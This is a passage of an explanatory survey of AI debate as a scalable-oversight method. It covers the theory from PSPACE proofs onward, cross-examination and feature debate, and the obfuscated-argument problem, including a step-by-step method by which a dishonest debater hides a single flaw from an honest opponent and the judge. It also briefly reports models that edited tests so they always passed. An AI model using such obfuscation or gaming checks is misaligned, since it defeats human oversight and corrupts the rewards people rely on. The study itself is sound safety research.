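# When AI debate is predicted to fail: obfuscated arguments and other task structures

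## How AI debate works and what it is compared with

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, whose verdict settles the debate. The judge is either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. It belongs to the field of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call debate the best known protocol (a set of rules for who speaks and how the judge decides) in that field.

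The hope is that two AIs with opposed interests will show the judge the few facts that decide the question. How often this happens should depend on the question. A judge could instead hear from one AI or none, which is simpler and takes fewer resources. Since 2018, theorists have made fairly definite predictions about which tasks a judge should do better on with debate than with either alternative, and they have had to revise them more than once. Experimenters have so far tested only some of these predictions.

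### The oversight problem

Developers shape an AI model's behaviour largely by rewarding some outputs over others. When a computer can check the output, such as a numerical answer or a program that must pass tests, the reward is easy to compute and fairly reliable. For other tasks, developers depend on people's ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce what raters prefer.

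Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot demonstrate a backflip for a robot with an unfamiliar body, but can still tell a good one from a bad one. In still harder tasks, a person cannot judge the answer even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle or the output is too large. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one contract does what the client wanted, and training requires ratings of many contracts.

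Size is only one reason AI work is hard to supervise. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes dozens of choices its instructions don't mention, and some of the rules it should follow are unwritten. For instance, it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper may be unable to tell that it did this. Supervision errors can also affect how models behave on other tasks. Li and colleagues cite cases in which models learned to cheat in faulty programming exercises, for example by editing the tests so that they always passed, and then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

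### From verdict to training signal

In its simplest form the debate game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Both AIs see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and each AI learns to win as often as it can.

The verdict picks an answer and supplies the reward from which both AIs learn. Supplying the reward is its main purpose, since after training the model can simply answer questions without a debate. People don't have time to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues would have most of them judged by a reward predictor, a model trained to imitate human verdicts. They expect the predictor to need less skill than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

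AI debate depends on an assumption, which Irving and colleagues say needs to be tested, that it is harder to lie in the debate game than to refute a lie. If so, a model playing to win should settle on honesty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion for whether a debate's rules achieve this. One AI answers a question drawn from some pool, the other disputes the answer, and the judge's decision determines the payoff. The rules succeed if the first AI answers almost every question in the pool correctly at every equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium is a state in which neither AI can do better by changing only its own strategy.

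*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the argument a developer would need to claim that debate had made a model safe. It adds the practical condition that honesty must remain the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits on computing power, because otherwise training will never produce honest debaters. This condition is much harder to meet than the first.

A judge does more harm in training by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the first mistake teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while the second only withholds a reward. Much of the case for including an opponent is that it should reduce how often judges accept wrong answers.

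### One debate, from pull request to library version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the process with a software-engineering AI that writes large pull requests (batches of proposed changes to a program). An expert could review each one line by line during training, but this would be slow and expensive. In debate, a second AI reviews the pull requests instead.

The coding AI submits its changes and claims that they work. The reviewing AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coding AI traces the function through that input, step by step, to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses), and claims that the library function does not behave as the coding AI described. The coding AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation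 does not match the version of the library that the program uses in production.

At this point the human judge can quickly look up which version is installed, without having to read or understand the pull request.

For the lookup to be useful, the reviewer had to know which part of the code to challenge, and the judge had to be justified in treating one small fact as evidence about the whole. A reviewer who suspected a bug but did not know where it was would have steered the debate towards a sound part of the code and lost. If the coding AI turns out to be right about the library, this one objection fails, and the rest of the code remains unexamined. The verdict is therefore evidence about the pull request only if we assume that a capable reviewer, playing to win, would have raised its best objection. Irving and colleagues make the same point about the board game Go. The right opening move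 depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a single game between two strong players is good evidence about it, and a novice can count the final score.

### Subclaims, trees and the judge as an oracle

A subclaim is a smaller statement that a debater offers in support of a claim. In the pull request example, "the changes work" has the subclaim "the function returns the right value for this input", which has its own subclaim, "the library call behaves as documented". A debater who keeps splitting claims into subclaims produces an argument tree. Its width *q* is the number of subclaims at each split, and its depth *d* is the number of splits from top to bottom. The statements at the bottom are small enough for the judge to check.

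A tree of width *q* and depth *d* has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> statements at the bottom, so ten subclaims per split and four splits give 10,000. In a recursive debate, the AIs keep splitting whichever subclaim they dispute. They follow a single path down the tree, so after four splits the judge has one statement to assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a standard case, the claim that a long computation was carried out correctly. The debater splits this into one claim for each half of the computation, then halves again until the dispute concerns a single step. A computation of about a million steps takes twenty rounds.

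That argument is also conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any one of its steps is false. Mathematical proofs usually have this form, and so do many claims that a piece of code works. Other arguments tolerate errors. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that most of the 99 published papers in a field support some modelling assumption. If a debater says that 50 papers support it, one bad paper among the 50 overturns the majority, and an opponent has to check them all. If the debater says that 66 do, the majority claim can be false only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so an opponent who checks one at random then has at least about a one in four chance of finding an error. The two cases have the same number of papers and the same rule for combining them, and differ only in the margin.

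To prove results about such games, theorists replace the judge with a judgment oracle, a mathematical stand-in for human judgment that takes a single question and returns yes or no. The debaters and the judge's instructions can put questions to the oracle, but nobody can see how it reaches its answers. Theorists can then measure supervision by counting the questions the protocol puts to the oracle. The oracle's answer counts as the truth, so the basic model does not account for a judge who is tired, biased or outmatched.

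Theorists judge a debate protocol by two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win. In a pull request review, a coding AI with correct code and honest arguments should prevail whatever the reviewer tries. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim can be beaten, so some reviewer can defeat a coding AI whose code is broken. Either guarantee is trivial to provide alone, because a judge could accept every claim to get completeness or reject every claim to get soundness. Providing both is harder, and whether a debater can win also depends on its computing power. Irving and colleagues proved a result in 2018 for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one may offer an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is flawed although neither can find the flaw with a reasonable amount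 of computation.

### The two simpler arrangements

In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it with no opponent present. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline, with an expert who argues for the correct answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

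In direct judging, the judge decides without any AI arguments. This baseline measures how well the judge does unaided, so a protocol that cannot beat it adds work without improving the judge's decisions.

Each comparison answers a different question, so studies that report only one are easy to misread. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) use consultancy to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They concede that it is probably a weak baseline. Half the time, a judge in consultancy hears only the case for the wrong answer, whereas a judge in a debate always hears a case for the right one. Elasky and colleagues therefore prefer open consultancy, in which the AI defends an answer it produced itself, and their critic may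 either agree with that answer or attack it. Because the AI is no longer forced to lie, this is a fairer test of what the opponent adds.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task they tried, but direct judging was harder to beat, and the result depended on the task. Debate clearly beat direct judging when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge had not seen. Judges who read the article themselves did better still, which suggests that the debaters were mostly making up for information the experimenters had withheld. On questions with no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over direct judging.

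Direct judging has its own flaw, which accuracy figures do not show. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that an AI rewarded for agreeing with an unaided judge learns to give whatever answer the judge already believes. This does no harm on easy questions, but on questions too hard for the judge, where scalable oversight has to work, it trains the AI to repeat human error.

### What it is about a task that should matter

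The most obvious property is the length of the supporting argument. If a judge can read the whole case in a few minutes, an opponent has little to add, and direct judging or ordinary human feedback is enough. Debate should be useful when the full argument tree is far too large to read but a path through it is short. In practice, Shah and colleagues warn, a task may also be so complex that current systems cannot argue about it competently, and training cannot get started.

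How much a single error damages an argument is a separate matter, and it can help or hurt debate. If a long argument depends on every step being true and one is false, an unaided judge has almost no chance of evaluating it correctly, because they would have to check every step. This is the best possible case for a debater who can find the false step, since a single objection to it is enough to win.

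Debate's success therefore depends heavily on whether the debaters can locate errors. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 statements at the bottom of the tree is false. A reviewer who knows where it is can expose it in a single debate, but one who has to guess which subclaim to dispute will reach it only once in 10,000 debates on average, which gives almost no training signal, even though the task is the same size and the judge is equally good. If the argument could absorb many errors before its conclusion failed, as with the 66 papers, a false conclusion would require many false subclaims, and guessing would be workable.

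Debate depends on breaking a claim into parts that a judge can check, and some claims may not break down this way. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI may act on statistical patterns in a huge dataset, or on concepts learned from experience that have no short description in ordinary language. Such an AI could be right about a medical scan or a chess position but unable to support its answer. Its opponent would have the same problem, and the judge would have to choose between two unsupported assertions.

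## 2018 to 2020: what debate can settle when the debaters have unlimited computing power

The first prediction about which tasks suit debate came from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm, gave the two AIs unlimited computing power, and asked which questions debate would then answer correctly. They found that the judge could settle many more kinds of question with two debaters than alone or with a proof from one AI.

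### From P to PSPACE

The algorithm that stands in for the judge reads a statement and outputs true or false. It has to run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For example, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps on an input of *n* symbols runs in polynomial time and needs 10,000 steps when *n* = 100. An algorithm that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps does not run in polynomial time and needs about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for an input of the same length.

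P is the class of questions that such an algorithm can answer by itself, and it corresponds to direct judging. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a short proof that the algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof was to find. Suppose the question is whether an enormous sudoku grid has a solution. Finding one may be hopeless for the judge, but if an AI hands over a completed grid, the judge can check it quickly. One AI offering a proof therefore extends the judge's reach from P to NP. (A judge who can also put random questions to the single AI can check more than this, which became important to the theory in 2026.)

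If the grid has no solution, the AI has nothing to show the judge, and nobody knows of a type of short proof that works for every such grid. An opponent can help the judge check claims of this kind. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the judge is choosing where to go on holiday and can compare two destinations but can't survey them all. Alice suggests Alaska. If a better destination exists, Bob will name it and win, so Alice wins only by naming the best one. Formally, she is claiming that there is an *x* such that for every *y* the judge prefers *x* to *y*.

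Each further statement adds another layer. Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

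The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The two-line proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE question can be written in the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move such that...", ending in a condition that is easy to check. Alice picks the moves, Bob picks the replies, and the judge checks the condition.

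### Why one path is enough

The possible debates form a tree, with a branch for each thing a debater might say, and the judge sees only one path through it. One path can be enough if both debaters play perfectly. Working backwards from the judge's verdict at each ending gives every position, including the opening one, a definite winner. A position is winning for Alice if it is her turn and at least one continuation wins for her, or if it is Bob's turn and all continuations win for her. A perfect player in a winning position can keep it winning whatever the opponent says, so the verdict at the end of the path is also the correct verdict on the opening claim.

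Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but doesn't have time to test all sixteen.

1. Alice has to divide her seven primes between the two halves of the range. She says four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second.
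2. She divides the three into one in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob disputes 13–16.
3. She divides the two into one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes 15–16.
4. She has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and she picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her figures must add up, so at least one half has a false count at every split. If she had claimed six, she could have told the truth at every split, and Bob would have had no winning reply. Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so a debate over all numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup> takes about 100 rounds, and the judge still does only some addition and one primality test.

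Bob won because he knew which half was wrong, which requires the true count for each half. For numbers of 100 binary digits, the best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>50</sup> steps, or about a million billion. If Bob guessed instead, and Alice's total was off by one, his chance of catching her would be 1 in 16 in the small example and 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> in the large one.

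The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the false branch. The class of problems that debate can settle also shrinks without perfect play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 list of oversight methods ranked by the problems they can reach, notes that debate falls short of PSPACE if we count only the answers that a polynomial-time human could verify.

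### What the authors doubted

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and they don't expect any practical AI system to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem to mean that, in principle, the quality of supervision need not limit what an AI can safely learn to do. The theorem assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake. They think debate works once a judge is competent enough, but they don't know whether people are.

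Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof that runs to thousands of pages in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in one particular lemma. Having committed to a location, she cannot keep raising new objections, and the dispute narrows to a single logical inference. But the judge may have to check that inference without understanding the words in it, which Irving and colleagues expect readers to find unsettling.

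Chance causes a different problem. Splitting a long simulation in half and disputing one half works only if each step has one correct outcome. If every step involves chance, Alice can choose how each one turns out. She could describe a thousand coin tosses that all came up heads, and no single toss would look suspicious. Bob could expose this lie by pointing to the total, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a telltale sign like this always exists, and they leave the problem open. They are also unsure about arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. If the pieces simply add up, one debater can state the total and the other can dispute any part of it. If they combine in a more complicated way, this method may not give the right answer.

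The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. An honest and a dishonest debater saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it was right 88.9% of the time if the dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance. When the dishonest debater could win with any wrong digit, accuracy fell to 74.4%. The gap was wider with four pixels, where accuracy was 85.2% if the dishonest debater had to name a digit in advance and 59.7% if it didn't.

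This experiment is weak evidence for debate as such. The debaters searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, which is close to the unlimited computing power the theorem assumes. The baseline was random pixels, so the experiment didn't test how well the judge would have done with pixels from one debater. It does show how much it matters whether a lying debater has to commit to an answer.

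### Cross-examination

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles before judges who did not know the subject. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (early 2020) that dishonest debaters often used ambiguity to avoid being caught. Judges could not simply penalise vagueness, because with only 250 characters for an argument, even an honest debater had to be somewhat vague.

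In one of their examples, again about primes, a debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. When challenged on the first figure, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and when challenged on the second, 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, but the total then counts 5 twice.

An honest opponent can clear up an ambiguous word by asking about it, but this doesn't work when the debate is about something too big to describe fully. For example, a computation of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps may hold more in memory at any moment than the whole transcript of the debate. Alice can then give only a vague description of the memory at the halfway point. Many exact states may fit her description and the first half of the computation, and many others may fit her description and the second half, with none fitting both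 halves. Whichever half Bob disputes, she can choose a reading of her description that makes that half true. Ordinary debate can't overcome this limit. As Barnes and colleagues point out, a computer could solve any debate game by searching through the possible transcripts with only enough memory for one transcript, so debates of polynomial length can't settle problems outside PSPACE.

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so when Bob asks it whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, it doesn't know which figure he means to attack. If it says no, the second figure is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the figures don't support the total. If different copies give different answers, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

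In the long computation, the copies' usual answers form a fixed record of every bit of memory at every step. Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can work out the record, find a step where it goes wrong, and lead the debate to it by disputing one half at a time. The judge then reads the few bits involved in that step. If Alice tries to change one of them, Bob quotes a copy that contradicts her.

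This raises the class from PSPACE to NEXP, the questions where every "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Alice's record can serve as such a proof. Nobody writes it out, and the judge looks at only one place in it.

Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination also helped in several of their physics debates, but they had doubts about using it to train AI. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of the same model, while still agreeing with its earlier copies. They suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge. The NEXP result is therefore a weaker guide to what developers could build than the PSPACE theorem, and Bob needs even more computing power to use it.

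### Questions on which honest debaters lose

Irving and colleagues had shown that a suitable judge exists for every PSPACE problem. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) asked which questions one particular kind of judge would get wrong. Their model, which they call feature debate, resembles the digit experiment. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to a question is the value of some function of those features. The debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time over *N* rounds. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish them.

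The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each feature, but doesn't consider that a debater may have chosen that feature to mislead. After *N* arguments from each side, the judge forms a final estimate, and a debater gains if their answer is closer to this estimate than the opponent's.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, optimal debaters tell the truth, because either one could reveal every relevant feature alone. This guarantee no longer holds if the answer depends on *N* + 1 features. In the worst world, the debate's answer can be as wrong as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half on a scale from 0 to 1. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

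**Unfair questions** need more argument to support one side than the other. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on. They are, but the judge thinks each is equally likely to be on or off. An honest debater with five turns can reveal only five switches, and the opponent uses its five turns on something irrelevant. The judge then puts the chance that the remaining switches are all on at 1 in 32. Because debaters gain by matching the judge, the best strategy for both is to answer about 3%, even though the correct answer is 100%.

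**Unstable questions** leave the outcome uncertain until the last argument. Whether an odd number of the ten switches is on depends on every switch, so after nine of them the judge is still at 50%. The problem is worse if the judge expects almost every switch to be off, because each switch that turns out to be on moves the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, and whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by swapping the speaking order. If the result changes a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

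A dishonest debater can stall by asking distracting questions. In the holiday debate, the passport objection sounds decisive but has an answer, and the honest debater has to use a turn to give it. If the debate stops before that turn, the judge chooses Alaska. In the formal version, a single objection can require any number of replies.

The first two results don't contradict the 2018 theorem, because feature debate restricts what the debaters may say. Conjunctive claims such as "all ten switches are on" were supposed to be ideal for debate, and this one is easy to settle in the game of Irving and colleagues. Alice claims that all ten are on, and Bob then has to name one that is off. He can't, so she wins in one round. The odd-or-even question is also easy there. Alice states whether the number is odd or even for each half of the switches, Bob disputes one half, and they reach a single switch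 within four rounds. Feature debate forbids such summaries, so an honest debater has to supply every fact individually. Kovařík and Carey say that high-level claims, and commitments that a debater can't later abandon, seem critical to whether debate succeeds.

The most favourable case in their model is independent evidence, where each argument shifts the odds by a fixed factor whatever else the judge has heard. Questionnaire answers from unconnected people are an example. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one side has ten arguments that each double the odds in its favour, and the other side has three of the same strength. After three arguments each, the judge is back at even odds. After five turns each the odds are 4 to 1, and after ten they reach the correct value of 128 to 1. Speaking last gives no advantage, and the error at any point is the difference between what the two sides have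 left unsaid. If the strongest arguments come first, the judge can also put an upper limit on that error and sometimes stop early.

Debate also does well when some features matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey consider a version where each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. After 25 rounds, the error is at most 1/32 of the most the answer could vary.

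### How much of the debate the judge has to read

The PSPACE theorem requires only that the judge's work be polynomial, which could still mean reading a very long transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked for the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, counting bits of the question as well as bits of the debate. They found that a number proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for everything that debate can settle. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the addition of a fixed reference table for each length of question.)

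Their method has the debaters do the judge's work. They first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step, and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is close to the theoretical minimum, since a judge needs to read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question. But the upper bound depends on the number of steps in the judge's calculation. By their formula, the judge would need to read only 43 bits for a calculation with a trillion steps.

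The idea of a judge who reads only a small part of a debate goes back to the 1990s. In *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* states their result that every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-length debate in which the judge inspects only a constant number of bits. This number can stay below the 2026 minimum because their judge picks places in the debate at random and may read the question without it counting toward the total.

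The 2026 result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Bob has to find the one wrong step in a record that may be enormous, so the method saves the judge time but gives Bob more work. It also needs a judge whose reasoning Alice can write out step by step, and nobody has such a description of a person's judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters can't see how the judge works.

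### The prediction in early 2020

These results showed fairly clearly when a second debater helps. If a short proof exists that the judge can check, one AI can supply it and no opponent is needed. Debate should do better than a single AI when the full argument is too long to read but splits into parts that a debater can summarise briefly, as in counting, deterministic computations and board games. For these questions, debate should work even when the argument has many steps that must all be correct.

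Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so they tested it on physics puzzles, where the reasoning is less exact. They did not expect it to work when debaters know a fact only from observation. They dropped a question about a falling slinky because videos showed clearly what happens but none of the debaters could explain why. Kovařík and Carey's results suggest that debate may also fail on questions that depend on many facts at once, if the debaters have no reliable way to summarise them.

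The prediction also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues already called this assumption unrealistic. In one of their physics debates, the honest side was fairly sure that an argument was wrong but could not say where.

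## 2020: arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

The physics debate was about how far water squirts from two pipes. Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, argued both sides herself. She was confident that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which states that the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and therefore a longer jet. The argument had to contain a mistake, because Bernoulli's principle also ignores friction and can't contradict the frictionless answer. But Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side couldn't say what the mistake was.

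The judge could have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on the judge doing this, because they doubted that weighing one large argument against another would work in subjects the judge doesn't understand. They wanted the judge to settle one small claim, which requires the honest debater to know which claim to attack.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose by constructing an obfuscated argument, and said they had no solution. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when perfect play takes too much computing power. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create such cases in ordinary language, and that the resulting arguments looked much like honest ones.

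### Who debated, and about what

The debaters stood in for capable AI systems and the judges for their human supervisors, so the debaters had to know more than the judges. Barnes told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the debaters were people who had studied and thought about physics, and that the judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. Others were about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

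At first, judges recruited online gave poor verdicts, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then introduced a screening test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second requirement ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them.

In 2019 the researchers aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. By August 2020 the judges had five minutes and judged only the final round. That month Barnes, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, advertised for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to argue the dishonest side. Their opponents would be trained honest debaters, a role for which she offered $30 an hour. The researchers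 expected that an honest debater who understood why their answer was right would win after some practice.

### The loopholes that the rules closed

In the early debates, which had few rules, dishonest debaters had easier ways to win, such as avoiding the point. For example, when an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and then raised a question of their own. Barnes and colleagues found that even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

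The researchers responded by adding rules. Both debaters had to state explicit subclaims and object to each other's, and the debate then moved to one disputed subclaim. A dishonest debater could still make a series of statements that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers let debaters also dispute which answer the statements supported. Cross-examination dealt with ambiguous words.

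Another rule determined who chose the next subclaim to dispute. The judge can't choose well, because a layperson can't tell which of two physicists is right when each says the other has made a mistake. The debaters know whose mistake is real, so the researchers let them choose but deducted a small part of their score each time. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points several times, reach the mistake and regain the points by winning, while a dishonest debater who is attacking a correct argument keeps losing points and finds nothing.

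Debaters also had to be able to express uncertainty. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says so while a dishonest one claims 99.99%. If the judge checks the statement and picks the debater whose figure was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome provided for one figure over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 when the statement is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, which is a loss on average.

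These rules made it much harder to win by evasion or bluffing. But the rule for choosing a subclaim, like the 2018 theorem, relies on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. Dishonest debaters could still win with arguments whose mistake the honest debater couldn't locate.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a general method, which doesn't require the dishonest debater to know where the error will end up.

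1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim is substantial enough that, if it is false but you may assume it, you can use it to support your answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
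5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
6. Defend whichever part your opponent disputes in the same way.

If the answer is wrong, at least one of the two parts in step 5 must be wrong, but the opponent doesn't know which. If they dispute the subclaim, about half the time it is true, and the dishonest debater can defend a true statement. If they dispute the step from the subclaim to the answer, the dishonest debater is allowed to assume the subclaim, which about half the time is a false premise that helps them. After many rounds, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false premises that a false conclusion is easy to defend.

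Barnes and Christiano also describe a version in formal logic, which hides exactly one false statement. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi, and offers two subclaims:

- (1) A is true.
- (2) If A is true, then F is true.

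If A is true, (2) is false. If A is false, (1) is false and (2) is true. Bob therefore knows that one of the two is false, but he can't tell which without settling A. Alice supports each subclaim in the same way, with a new fifty-fifty statement B for the first and C for the second:

- (1.1) If B is true, then A is true.
- (1.2) If (1.1) is true, then A is true.
- (2.1) If C is true, then (2) is true.
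- (2.2) If (2.1) is true, then (2) is true.

Exactly one of these four statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

| The facts | The false statement |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1.1 |
| A is false, B is false | 1.2 |
| A is true, C is true | 2.1 |
| A is true, C is false | 2.2 |

Under this method, Alice supports each true statement with two true ones, and each false statement with one true and one false. She can therefore keep splitting statements until any given one at the bottom is almost certain to be true, even though her conclusion is false.

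### One flaw among a million statements

With two subclaims per split and twenty levels of splits, Alice's tree has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 statements at the bottom, and one of them is false. Bob disputes one of the two subclaims in each round. If he has to guess every time, he reaches the false statement about once in a million debates. Otherwise, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins. Checking all the bottom statements, at one minute each, would take a judge almost nine years of full-time work.

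Penalizing debaters for each subclaim they choose makes matters worse for Bob. If each penalty is a thousandth of the value of a win, twenty choices lose him 2% of that value for about a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so he does better by not disputing the argument.

These odds depend heavily on how little Bob knows. He finds the flaw about once in 1,250 debates if he can pick the false branch 70% of the time in each round, but about once in eight if he can pick it 90% of the time. The method therefore needs subclaims that are close to 50% likely, because Bob could use any clear lean to decide where to look. An honest debater also doesn't need to know exactly where the error is, as long as they can reliably pick the false branch at every split.

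Barnes and colleagues had already described a similar weakness in early 2020, using a counting problem. Suppose both debaters know the exact number of primes in a range of 1,024,000 numbers. They can also count the primes exactly in any stretch of 1,000 numbers, but for ranges between those sizes they only have good estimates. Alice overstates the total by 10. When she divides it between the two halves, she starts from her estimates and adds about 5 to each. Bob can't tell which half is wrong, because his own estimates are not that precise. Alice needs to add less with each further split. After ten splits, only around 10 of the 1,024 short stretches have a wrong count if her estimates are good, so Bob reaches one of them in about 1% of debates.

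The judge, the rules and the type of question are the same as in the earlier prime-counting game, which Bob always won. This game differs only in what Bob can work out.

### A composite number whose factors nobody knows

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published those primes. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

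A computer can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. For example, if *n* is an odd prime, then 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For *n* = 15, 2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. A similar test on RSA-2048 takes a few thousand multiplications.

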